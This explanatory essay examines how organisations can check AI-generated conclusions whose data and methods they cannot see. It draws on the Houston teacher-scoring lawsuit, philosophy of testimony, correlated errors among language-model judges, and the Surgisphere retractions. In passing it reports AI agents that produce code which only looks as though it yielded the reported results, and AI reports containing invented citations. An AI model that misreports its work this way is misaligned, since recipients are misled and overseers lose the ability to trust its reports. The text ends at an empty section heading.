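# Acting on AI-generated conclusions without access to the underlying data or methods

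## What is missing when only the conclusion is delivered

Hospitals, lenders, courts, governments and firms now act on scores, findings and reports from AI systems, and many of them receive only the conclusion, without the data, software or analysis behind it. The organisation needs some way to check the conclusion, and somebody has to answer for it if it is wrong. Both problems are older than AI, but AI has made it very easy to produce analysis that looks finished. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code interpreter) can write a fluent scientific report in minutes, while the reader still has to trace which evidence supports each sentence.

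In 2012, the Houston Independent School District began using the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS) of the software company SAS to score its teachers. EVAAS is a statistical model, of a much older kind than today's generative AI, that uses pupils' test results to estimate how much each teacher contributed to the pupils' progress. Houston changed its policies so that teachers could lose their jobs because of low scores. According to Courthouse News, the district also announced a goal of firing 85% of the teachers it rated as ineffective. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), described the use of privately developed algorithms to dismiss teachers as a question new to its circuit.

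Three parties appear in this case and in most others like it. The supplier, here SAS, produces the conclusion or runs the system that does. The recipient, here the district, acts on a conclusion it did not produce. The affected person, here the teacher, bears the effects. Each party knows less than the one before it about how the conclusion was reached. SAS had the code, the equations and the data. It refused to share its algorithms even with the district, and according to Midpage's summary of the case, the district did not verify or audit the scores. Teachers received summary reports and lists of the pupils linked to them. A teacher could not have verified her score by trying harder, because EVAAS scores depend on one another. *Audrey Amrein Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM* (Ravitch, 2017) reproduces a passage of the opinion in which the court reasoned that a teacher would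 need the data behind every other teacher's score to verify her own.

The supplier may not have the full working either, and may truthfully say so when a recipient asks for it. In CGP's *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026), an association of US government contractors objected to a draft purchasing clause because most contractors only integrate or use another company's language model and cannot compel that company to disclose the intermediate steps behind an output.

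### The kinds of missing access

The most obvious gap is the raw data, the individual records behind the conclusion. Without them, nobody can recompute a figure or notice that the same patients appear twice. Academic research is a useful benchmark because its norms favour openness more than commerce does. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They obtained the data for about 24% of the papers, and both data and code for about 20%.

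The model or code may be missing instead, and code alone does not always show whether it produced the reported result. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found that 83% of them release code but only 38% release seeds and execution traces. A seed is the starting number that makes a run with random elements repeatable, and a trace is a log of what the program did. An agent can leave the same files whether it obtained the reported number with its code or only wrote code that looks plausible. *Beyond the Text* (2026) could audit only 96 of 188 collections of reports, code and results by automated research agents. In 79 cases a dataset or a saved copy of a trained model was unavailable, and in 10 the source code was unavailable.

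Recipients also seldom see a list of the analytic choices on which competent analysts may differ, such as whom to include, what to adjust for, and how to treat missing values. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) noted that researchers make many such choices during a study, that these can affect the results, and that most scientists did not use the tools available for recording them.

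A record of abandoned analyses is rarer still, and without it, a reader who has everything else can be misled. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. An analyst who runs twenty independent tests where no real effect exists therefore has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). A report that presents only that result looks the same as a report of one planned test. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, 2026) found signs of such selection across 110 published articles. The original test results clustered just above the significance threshold, and the cluster disappeared when other researchers redid the analyses.

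Finally, the recipient may not know that AI was involved. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* summarises a survey from late 2024 and early 2025 in which 57% of employees said they hide their use of AI and present its work as their own, and 66% said they rely on its output without evaluating its accuracy. Recipients who later suspect AI use cannot always confirm it. Robles (2026), in *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents*, describes an appeals board that could conclude only that AI may have been used.

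Purchasing rules only partly help. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, issued a clause on AI in autumn 2026. It covers AI that the government buys but generally not AI that a contractor uses internally (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), so it would usually not apply to a consultant's report written with a chatbot. When the government itself uses AI, the people it judges are the ones who lack access to the data and methods. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reported in October that no federal acquisition rule governs how agencies use AI to evaluate bids.

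A supplier can provide extensive documentation without closing any of these gaps. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, use the term "epistemic access" for a user's practical ability to inspect, interpret and contest the basis of an output. In their account, citations alone do not provide it. The user must also be able to tell whether a cited source supports the particular claim, and have some way to get the output corrected if it does not.

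### Reproducing, testing and tracing a result

Reproducing a result means obtaining it again from the same data with the same method. Success shows that the reported analysis produced the reported number. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* reports that in a study by Miske and colleagues, independent analysts precisely reproduced 77% of papers when they had both data and code, but only about 11% when they had to rebuild the dataset from its original source. A failure to reproduce a finding does not prove it false, since the description of the method may be incomplete.

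Robustness is the degree to which a conclusion holds when analysts apply other defensible methods to the same data. A result can reproduce perfectly and still not be robust. An old comparison of two kidney-stone treatments, open surgery and a less invasive procedure called PCNL, shows this. Glymour (2026) uses the comparison to teach medical librarians in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*. The figures count the patients whose treatment succeeded.

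| | Open surgery | PCNL |
|---|---|---|
| Stones under 2 cm | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Stones of 2 cm or more | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

Someone who reported only the bottom row would conclude that PCNL works better, with a success rate of 82.6% compared with 78.0% for open surgery. Anyone with the data could repeat the division and get the same percentages, yet open surgery did better on both small and large stones. The totals favor PCNL because doctors tended to choose it for the easier cases. Small stones accounted for 270 of the 350 PCNL patients, but only 87 of the 350 who had open surgery. If both treatments had faced the combined mix of patients (51% small stones, 49% large) with the success rates in the table, open surgery would have succeeded in about 83.3% of cases and PCNL in about 77.9%.

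A hospital that received only the sentence "PCNL has the higher success rate" could not discover this. It would need the stone sizes and would need to know that the analyst had pooled them. It would also need to judge which alternative analyses are defensible, because splitting or adjusting the data is not always right. In Glymour's counter-example, exercise lowers the risk of heart attack partly by lowering cholesterol, so an analyst who adjusts for cholesterol removes part of the benefit that the study set out to measure.

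The kidney-stone reversal is a textbook case, but milder failures of robustness are common. Brodeur's project reproduced more than 85% of the claims it examined. When the reanalysts made other reasonable choices, 72% of the originally significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction, but only 45% did when they changed how the outcome was measured. The articles came from journals that require authors to share data and code, so research with hidden materials may well do worse. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026) gave the data behind each of 100 claims to at least five analysts. For 34 of the claims, all the analysts agreed with the original conclusion.

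External validation tests whether a model works in a place or period other than the one it was built on. Analysts compare the model's outputs with what actually happened there. A model can be reproducible and robust on one hospital's records and still do badly in a hospital with older patients or different record-keeping. Recipients can run this test without the model's code if they have its outputs and the true outcomes.

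Provenance is a record of which data, sources and computations a statement came from. The W3C PROV technical standard describes such records in terms of entities (such as a dataset), activities (such as a calculation) and agents (whoever or whatever carried out the activity). Rasheed and colleagues argue that these records, and logs of an AI agent's actions, show what ran but not why a claim follows from it. A checker can use provenance to find the relevant evidence, but still has to judge whether it supports the claim.

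### Ways to check a conclusion

The checks open to a recipient differ mainly in how much they demand of the supplier:

- Test the output itself, for example for totals that do not add up or invented citations (references to works that do not exist, or not where the report places them).
- Compare the output with outside facts, such as public registers or the records of organisations that the report names.
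- Score past outputs against outcomes, by counting how often earlier predictions came true.
- Rerun the analysis on the original data, with the original code or an independent version of it.
- Send in an inspector, who sees the confidential material and reports on it to those who may not.
- Demand a proof, meaning a mathematical certificate that the recipient can verify without seeing everything behind it.

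A district with a Friday deadline can manage the first two of these on its own, though they catch only errors that are visible in the conclusion itself or in other evidence. Scoring past outputs takes time and needs an outcome to score against. Houston had no such outcome, because no later event reveals how much a teacher contributed to a class's progress, so the scores could not be proved wrong the way a weather forecast can.

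Reruns and inspections require either the supplier's consent or the legal power to compel them. The US Food and Drug Administration has that power over new medicines. *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* describes how the agency routinely obtains individual patient records from trials for marketing approval and reproduces the analyses itself. The article also describes a prominent publication which reported, based on six-month outcomes, that the painkiller celecoxib caused less major bleeding than similar drugs. Regulators who analysed the one-year outcomes specified in the trial plan did not confirm the benefit. A reader with only the publication could not have made that comparison. When no check is feasible, the recipient has to decide whether to believe the supplier, a problem philosophers discuss under the heading of testimony.

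### Reasons, correction and compensation

Being accountable for a conclusion can mean having to explain the reasons for it, correct it, or compensate for the harm it causes. These duties often fall on different parties, and a dispute about who is accountable can stall if people have different duties in mind.

Anyone who owes a person reasons for a conclusion must explain it in enough detail for that person to challenge it. The Houston teachers' union argued that teachers facing dismissal had a right to hear the evidence in enough detail to show that the decision was an error, Courthouse News reported. The district owed teachers reasons that SAS held. The magistrate judge let the claim go forward, finding that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores, as quoted by the American Federation of Teachers.

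Whoever owes a correction must find the error, fix it and undo what followed from it. The GSA clause covers part of this duty by requiring a contractor to tell the government within seven calendar days about any material change that degrades the performance or truthfulness of a model's outputs. Somebody must then trace the decisions that relied on those outputs. In Houston, even a simple data error would have been hard to correct, because a mistake in one teacher's record could affect the scores of others.

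The union sued the Houston school district, the recipient of EVAAS's conclusions, and the district settled in October 2017. *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (American School & University, 2017) reports that the district agreed to stop using EVAAS and to pay $237,000 in legal fees. A contract can divide compensation and legal costs between recipient and supplier, but the affected person has usually not signed it and has no say in the division.

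### When secrecy is legitimate

Suppliers sometimes withhold data to protect privacy rather than to avoid scrutiny. Medical and financial records describe people who never agreed to their publication, and removing names does not reliably conceal their identities. Miske and colleagues found 11 papers in their sample whose authors said they could not share data for ethical or legal reasons. Privacy is a good reason not to post such data on a website, but a much weaker reason to stop a regulator or an approved analyst from examining it in confidence, as the Food and Drug Administration's practice shows.

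Security can also justify withholding information. If a fraud-detection system's rules are published, fraudsters can learn what to avoid. A supplier that published complete logs to prove its diligence might also expose its customer's secrets. The GSA clause, for example, defines a category of information that arises from the government's use of AI and could reveal its nonpublic activities.

Trade-secret law protects investment in methods that a competitor could otherwise copy, but the supplier may still have to show that a secret exists. In a ruling on a school district's records, the Texas Attorney General cited the state's requirement that a trade-secret claim rest on "specific factual evidence", and added that a public body cannot escape its disclosure duties merely by signing a contract. Even a genuine trade secret needs protection mainly from competitors, not from an auditor bound to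 confidentiality. The Houston district could have asked for such an audit before it tied anyone's job to the scores.

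## When it is reasonable to believe a source whose evidence you cannot see

Nobody can personally check most of what they believe about medicine, physics or the economy. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) lists beliefs for which he has no evidence himself, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of them, but not for all of them. Calling such beliefs irrational would be odd, because it would mean that people become less rational as their society learns more and each of them can check a smaller share of its knowledge.

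Hardwig proposed that a person can have good reasons to believe a claim if they have good reasons to believe that someone else does. A patient who accepts a cardiologist's diagnosis usually cannot interpret the scan. The patient's evidence is that the cardiologist trained for years, looked at the scan, and gets referrals from other doctors. In Hardwig's view, this does not strengthen the case for the diagnosis, which is only as good as the cardiologist's own evidence. A chain of people who rely on one another must therefore end with someone who has done the inquiry. A hospital may rely on a software vendor that relies on a model developer, and if an AI agent did the analysis, the chain may end at a computation that no person has examined.

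Scientists depend on one another too. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, from a series of experiments that cost perhaps $10 million. The team measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 it was looking for, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concluded that either an individual can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), he called this reliance on colleagues at least partly blind. It depends on a colleague's character as well as her skill, since she has to be truthful, careful and aware of the limits of her own knowledge. He doubted that fear of punishment could substitute for good character, because institutions often fail to punish fraud.

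Critics answer that such trust is seldom blind, because people usually have indirect evidence, such as several confirmations of the same report or an expert's record of correct predictions. Miller and Freiman's *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour* summarises Boaz Miller's 2015 defence of Hardwig. Suppose a scientist relies on a colleague in two situations, with the same evidence of the colleague's trustworthiness in each, but the colleague's data are solid in one and defective in the other. The scientist gains knowledge only when the data are solid, so part of the justification for the belief must lie with the colleague. Recipients of AI-generated analysis face the same difficulty when they cannot tell whether an agent ran its code.

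### Default trust and earned trust

Philosophers disagree about how much a recipient must know about a source before believing it. Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, require independent grounds for trust, such as past experience of the source or similar ones. Non-reductionists allow people to believe what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, names Tyler Burge and Richard Foley as defenders of non-reductionism and suggests they adopted it because reductionism seemed hopeless. Nobody seems to have enough first-hand observations to establish, as reductionism would require, that people are generally reliable. Goldman was not fully convinced, because a small child usually sees what a speaker is talking about, and sees that the speaker sees it too, and so may collect decent evidence that people talk about things they are in a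 position to know.

Suppose an AI agent reports to a city council that a job-training scheme raised participants' earnings by 8%. A reductionist would ask how often this system gets such evaluations right. The council has nothing like the child's evidence, because none of its members watched the agent open the earnings data. The quality of the report's writing is a poor substitute for that evidence. Karnatak and colleagues cite research in which people treated fluent, confident presentation as a sign of credibility even when it did not reflect accuracy. Without a record of the system's performance, a reductionist would tell the council not to rely on the 8% figure.

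A non-reductionist could let the council believe the agent by default. Burge defended this default by arguing that an intelligible message normally comes from a rational source, and that a rational source is normally a source of truth. But a language model can produce intelligible messages whether or not it counts as a rational source. Evidence that the source is unreliable can also defeat the default. Goldman imagines a driver resting with closed eyes who hears someone describe the passing cars, then looks up and finds that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The council would be in the driver's position if it learned that the agent had never loaded the earnings data.

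It is less clear what the council should do if it knows only that AI reports sometimes contain invented citations. Non-reductionists still accept human testimony even though people sometimes lie. The answer depends on how often AI reports are wrong, which is the information the reductionist wanted at the start.

For an organisation, the two views are fairly close. They differ more over who has to produce evidence first. If the recipient may trust by default, the affected person must supply a reason for doubt, yet usually has the least access to the data, as the teachers did in Houston. That is a good reason to demand positive evidence from a supplier before anyone loses a job, even if default trust is fine when asking the way to the station.

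### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Default trust gives no guidance when two sources contradict each other, since nobody can believe both. A layperson could try to settle the question personally, but *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique of Goldman's approach, agrees with him that this is extremely unpromising when the experts have years of training. Goldman instead listed evidence that a layperson might use to choose between the experts:

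- the arguments each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people qualified to judge experts, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Laypeople can rarely assess an expert's arguments directly, because they don't know enough to judge most of the premises. They may still notice that one expert rebuts every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman considered this a reasonable but inconclusive sign of greater expertise. He gave much less weight to quick, smooth replies, since well-coached witnesses give them too. A language model replies quickly and smoothly on almost any subject and can generate a plausible-looking rebuttal to almost any objection, so these signs lose most of their value. The council can still check the parts of the argument that need no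 expertise, such as whether a cited evaluation exists. Questioning the model further helps only if its explanations reflect how it reached the answer.

Credentials are also a less reliable guide to a model's abilities than to a person's. A person who passes a professional examination is probably competent at similar tasks, but a model may do impressively on one task and fail on a similar one, a pattern Karnatak and colleagues describe as a "jagged frontier". A supplier may also replace the model after it has been appraised.

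Appraisal by another model can fail when both models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used leading models to mark other models' multiple-choice answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

A recipient that cannot see the data can still consider evidence about a source's interests. Goldman cites research finding that 38% of published studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions when their sponsors were non-profit, compared with 5% when their sponsors were pharmaceutical companies. A model has no financial interests, but its supplier does, and whoever commissioned the report may have reworded the request until the agent produced a welcome answer. Hardwig thought that laypeople should usually defer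 to experts, but he made an exception for evidence of bias or bad faith. He noted that such evidence matters more to laypeople than to an expert's peers, who can test the argument itself. A recipient without the data is in the layperson's position even if it employs excellent statisticians.

Goldman thought that a source's track record might be the best evidence for whether to trust it. In 2000 a layperson could not judge a prediction that Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check it. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some special way of knowing, and a layperson can recognise this without understanding the method. Models suit this test better than people in one respect, because an evaluator can run the same version of a model on thousands of past cases. Hospitals have done this with a sepsis score whose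 workings they could not inspect.

However, testing a model on old cases can overstate its accuracy if its training data contained the answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes, and found clusters of extreme values that may indicate such leakage. The council, like Houston, has a worse problem because it has no outcome to check the estimate against. Nobody will learn what the participants would have earned without the training scheme.

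### Agreement between sources that share their mistakes

Goldman used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to show that agreement from other experts may be worth nothing. Such agreement seems to be the easiest evidence to collect, because a recipient can put the same question to five models in a minute.

If a claim has even odds of being true, and a source's report that it is true is four times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the report multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 1 (a probability of 80%). If a second, independent source of the same quality agrees, the odds rise by another factor of four, to 16 to 1 (94%). But if the second source merely copies the first, it will repeat the report whether the claim is true or false, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. Ten independent sources would raise the odds to more than a million to one,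 but if nine of them copied the first, the odds would still be 4 to 1.

Even if a second source follows the first only 40% of the time, its agreement adds no evidence if it follows true and false claims equally often. To add evidence, it must be more likely to agree when the first source is right than when the first source is wrong. A second eyewitness meets this condition by having a separate view of the event. A critical reader can also meet it by working through the first source's reasoning in a way that would have exposed a mistake.

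Counting the sources on each side can mislead when some of them copy others. Suppose three sources support a claim, but two of them copied the third, and two independent sources reject it. If the odds start even and each independent source shifts them by a factor of 4, the supporters together multiply the odds by 4 and the opponents divide them by 16. That leaves odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% chance that the claim is true, even though most of the sources support it.

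Models from different companies can make the same mistakes without copying one another. Goldman pointed out that two experts who never influence each other may both have learned from the same third person, and large language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on one leaderboard and found that when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers.

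In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimated how much evidence a group of models provides. They asked language models to judge which of two answers was better, compared the verdicts with trusted labels, and measured the correlation between the judges' errors. This correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. A group of *n* judges with average error correlation *ρ* carries about as much statistical information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. For GPT, Claude and Grok, with a correlation of 0.56, this gives 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4 independent judges. The table shows results for 400 pairs of answers.

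| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models, each with two prompts (10 judges) | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok (3) | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| The same three plus three Gemini models (6) | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Those six plus the five open-weight models, one prompt each (11) | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

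A majority vote of the three strongest judges was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 92% for the average member, so voting helped little. Adding weaker models brought in more independent evidence but did not improve on that vote, because they were wrong much more often.

A correlation of 0.56 between two sources' errors would make their agreement much weaker evidence than if the errors were independent. If each source is right 80% of the time about yes-or-no claims and their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so their agreement brings even odds to 16 to 1. With errors correlated at 0.56, both are right about 73% of the time and both wrong about 13% of the time. Their agreement then brings even odds to only about 5.6 to 1 (85%), much closer to the result for a copy than for an independent source.

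Shared training data may not be the whole explanation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, which found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between its three models' forecasting errors, also suggests similar fine-tuning and architecture as possible causes. Hossain and colleagues did not identify a cause, but they found that adjusting for question difficulty, as measured by the weaker models' performance, left the correlation between the strongest models almost unchanged on the main benchmark.

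How often models share errors also varies by subject. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found some shared errors in science but almost none in mathematics, where wrong answers vary widely and agreement is a good sign of correctness. Shared errors were very common in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that answered a question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, lower than the best single model's 90.5%.

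A second model's agreement would therefore give the council some evidence, but less than it appears to, and the council could not tell how much less without some cases where it already knew the answer. The council would learn more if the second model analysed the raw earnings data instead of reading the first report. A human analyst with the same data would probably add more still. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified pupils' difficulties in mathematics tutoring sessions and agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with the consensus of human raters.

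### Testimony or an instrument reading

The discussion so far has treated the model as an expert, which many philosophers would call a mistake. Philosophers use "testimony" for any case of coming to believe something because a source says so, and on the standard view only people can be such sources. A person who makes a statement vouches for it and can be blamed if it is false, unlike a thermometer. On this view, an AI system's output is an instrument reading, and a recipient should ask about the system's calibration and operating range.

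Billy Wheeler argues in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots* (2020) that the capacity to deceive separates testifiers from instruments. A broken sundial, for example, misleads people but cannot deceive them. Since engineers can design robots to deceive, he concludes that some robots are testifiers.

In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020), Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller call the outputs of machines "quasi-testimony", which resembles human testimony in some conditions but differs from it in others. They wrote that machines make scripted assertions suited only to a restricted context, make different kinds of errors from people, and lack moral worth. The point about scripts is now outdated, since language models answer questions on almost any subject. The moral difference still matters, because a model cannot apologise to a borrower or pay damages.

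In practice, a recipient needs both the calibration data that would come with an instrument and a person who will answer for the statement. Miller and Freiman describe a useful precedent in Karin Knorr-Cetina's study of the particle physics laboratory CERN. Physicists there trusted "the experiment", meaning the people, equipment and procedure together. A recipient of an AI-generated report likewise relies on the model, data, staff and review together, and a fault in any of them can spoil the conclusion.

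### Trusting a reliable process

If nobody can follow how a system reached its output, a recipient might still trust it for being reliable. Reliabilism, a theory that Goldman developed in the 1970s, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. People had good reason to trust their eyesight long before anyone understood the retina. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) and called the result computational reliabilism. No person can survey every step of a large simulation, so a requirement of complete insight would rule out most of them. Durán and Formanek hold that a researcher may believe the results if the simulation is reliable. They name four sources of evidence for reliability:

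- verification and validation, meaning tests that the program computes what it should and that its results match the world
- robustness analysis, which looks for results that persist when the model's assumptions change
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the knowledge of experts who build and use such simulations

The main objection is that the recipient needs some way of knowing that the source is reliable. Someone who has never seen a system's outputs compared with outcomes may be unable to tell a reliable system from an unreliable one. Some reliabilists reply that a belief is justified if the process behind it is in fact reliable, whether or not the believer knows this, just as a toddler's eyesight justifies beliefs about the cat. That may be right as a theory of knowledge, but it does not help a council that must decide whether to act, or a school district that owes a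 dismissed teacher reasons.

People can learn whether a source is reliable without knowing how it works. For example, someone can compare a weather model's forecasts with the weather without knowing its equations. This works well where outcomes are clear and public. But with a closed commercial system, the supplier usually holds the verification records and employs most of the experts. If the supplier tells a recipient that the system is reliable, the recipient again has to decide whether to believe a source whose evidence it cannot see. The recipient can compile its own validation results and history of use, but only where outcomes become known.

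A system's overall accuracy can also be very different from its accuracy for a particular group. A system that is right 99% of the time for nine tenths of loan applicants, and 60% of the time for the rest, is right about 95% of the time overall. The 95% figure is no reason for an applicant in the smaller group to trust the system's conclusion.

Some reliabilists look at the person who trusts as well as the source. In *Believing on trust*, Kappel (2014) describes trust as a disposition to believe a source without first reasoning about it. He holds that such trust can ground knowledge if the person discriminates between sources and responds to reasons for doubt. According to Karnatak and colleagues' summary, Andrea Ferrario holds that confidence in an AI system is justified when it comes from an assessment process that tends to match perceived trustworthiness to actual trustworthiness. An organisation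 can apply this by asking whether its purchasing procedure would have rejected a bad system. Houston's probably would not have, since the district did not audit the scores.

### Secret technologies and the duty to look further

In *Justified Belief in a Digital Age* (2013), Boaz Miller and Isaac Record asked what people should do when search engines and other services filter information by undisclosed rules, so that users cannot tell whether the results are biased or incomplete. They argued that beliefs based on such results are less justified than they would be if the user knew how the filter worked or consulted other sources. Anyone about to act on the results has a responsibility to check them for bias and gaps as far as possible. How much checking is required depends partly on the person's circumstances and the tools available.

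This makes secrecy a matter of degree, and one recipient of a secret score can be more justified in believing it than another. A parent who looks up a teacher's rating has few ways to investigate it, but a large school district can refuse to sign the contract without an audit, so it has less excuse for ignorance. Goldman's point about independence also applies to the advice to consult additional sources, because a second model that shares the first one's mistakes is a poor additional source.

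### Recent accounts of trust in generative AI

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models hold no beliefs that could deserve trust. A model estimates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow the preceding text, then picks one and repeats the process. They argue that nothing in this procedure separates true continuations from false ones. More data and larger models improve the estimates but don't change the kind of process. In their view, giving a model access to documents makes it more convincing but doesn't give it knowledge. They use the word "Epistemia" for what happens when plausible language replaces evaluation, so that users feel they know something without having judged it.

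If this is right, Hardwig's 1991 account of trust cannot apply to the model itself, which has no honesty or conscientiousness to rely on. Its outputs could still be reliable, as a thermometer's readings can be even though it has no beliefs. We can measure how often a model's statements are true. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT, Claude and Grok judges and found them right 91% to 93% of the time on the main benchmark. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accept that outside mechanisms can tie an output to the facts. For example, an agent's output is tied to the facts if the agent runs code on real earnings data and reports what the code returned.

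In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) set aside the question of belief and define an epistemic AI agent by its behaviour, as one that pursues goals such as gaining knowledge or avoiding error without sustained human input, and whose actions change the information available to others. They propose that a trustworthy agent must demonstrate competence, be open to falsification and behave in epistemically virtuous ways, with technical records of provenance as support. The demand for falsification is useful. In the ordinary sense, a claim is falsifiable if some observation could show it to be wrong, and Houston's teacher scores would have failed that test. The researchers work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, so Goldman's advice to consider interests applies to them, although their proposal would make demands on their employer.

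Karnatak and colleagues ask when a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular output. Besides accuracy and the epistemic access described earlier, they require epistemic humility and resistance to epistemic injustice. A system shows epistemic humility if it signals the limits of its competence when the user is deciding whether to rely on it, and explains what to do about those limits. A general disclaimer does not count, and the signals must persist when a user pushes for confirmation. An accurate system can still fail this condition by overstating its certainty about answers that happen to be correct. A system fails to resist epistemic injustice if it marginalises what users or affected people know from their own experience.

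Computational reliabilists would probably find these conditions too strict. A well-tested medical score's record may give a doctor good reason to act on it, even if the score appears as a bare number she cannot question. Karnatak and colleagues developed their framework for generated text that people treat much like testimony, but they extend it to scores that people treat as authoritative, so the two views do conflict. The conflict is smaller if we separate what the recipient may believe from what it owes the affected person. A strong track record can justify a lender in believing a credit score, but it doesn't give a borrower a way to correct a false entry in her file.

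## Surgisphere: medical studies from a database no one else could open

In spring 2020 several well-known doctors relied on Sapan Desai for data they had not collected themselves, much as Hardwig's physicists relied on colleagues for measurements. Desai was a vascular surgeon who ran a small Illinois company called Surgisphere, which claimed to hold the electronic records of Covid-19 patients in hundreds of hospitals. In May, The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) each published a paper based on those records. Both journals retracted their papers in early June because nobody outside Surgisphere could confirm that the data were genuine.

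The papers describe conventional statistical methods, and generative AI did not cause the failure. The case matters for AI-generated conclusions because the doctors had outsourced the analysis to a supplier that kept the data hidden. A council that acts on an AI agent's report without access to the earnings data is in much the same position.

### What Surgisphere supplied

Desai founded Surgisphere while he was a resident physician, and it first produced medical guides and textbooks, according to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. By 2020 the company claimed to have detailed patient information from 1,200 hospitals and health facilities on six continents, as *Two huge COVID-19 studies are retracted after scientists sound alarms* (2020) reported.

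The NEJM paper, *Cardiovascular Disease, Drug Therapy, and Mortality in Covid-19* (2020), came out on 1 May and covered 8,910 patients in 169 hospitals. It concluded that certain common blood pressure drugs did not appear to raise the risk of death from Covid-19. On 22 May, Mehra, Desai and colleagues (2020) followed it in The Lancet with *Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19*, a study of 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals. It examined two malaria drugs, chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were then giving to Covid-19 patients. It reported that 18.0% of patients who took hydroxychloroquine alone died in hospital, compared with 9.3% of those who took neither drug.

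If doctors gave the drug mainly to sicker patients, the raw difference could mislead, as the pooled kidney-stone totals did. After adjusting for age, weight, existing illnesses and other factors, the paper reported a death rate about a third higher for hydroxychloroquine patients than for similar untreated patients (a hazard ratio of 1.335). The adjustments removed most of the gap, but a reader without the data could not tell whether they removed enough. The paper disclosed at least one questionable choice. If a patient's record did not mention a condition, the analysis assumed the patient did not have it, so a hospital with patchy records would appear to have healthier patients.

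The paper gave a long account of quality control but did not name any hospitals. It described automated transfers that captured all of each hospital's data, manual checks for missing values, and certification under two ISO standards for management and information security.

Desai's co-authors on the Lancet paper were Mandeep Mehra of Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital, Frank Ruschitzka of University Hospital Zürich, and Amit Patel of the University of Utah. Mehra and Patel also signed the NEJM paper, with SreyRam Kuy and Timothy Henry. In a review of the affair a year later, The Hospitalist reported that none of Desai's co-authors appeared to have had access to Surgisphere's data. According to the NEJM retraction, "all the authors were not granted access to the raw data". Desai signed it too, which seems to imply that he could not see his own company's records, as a news report republished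 by MyJoyOnline pointed out.

Pesquisa FAPESP found that Desai and his co-authors had never worked together before these papers, so the others could not judge his character from past work with him, as Hardwig's kind of trust requires. It also reported that both journals agreed to speed up peer review because of Mehra's reputation. Mehra's credentials were real, but they were evidence of his skill as a heart specialist, not of the quality of a database he had not examined.

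### Who acted, and how fast

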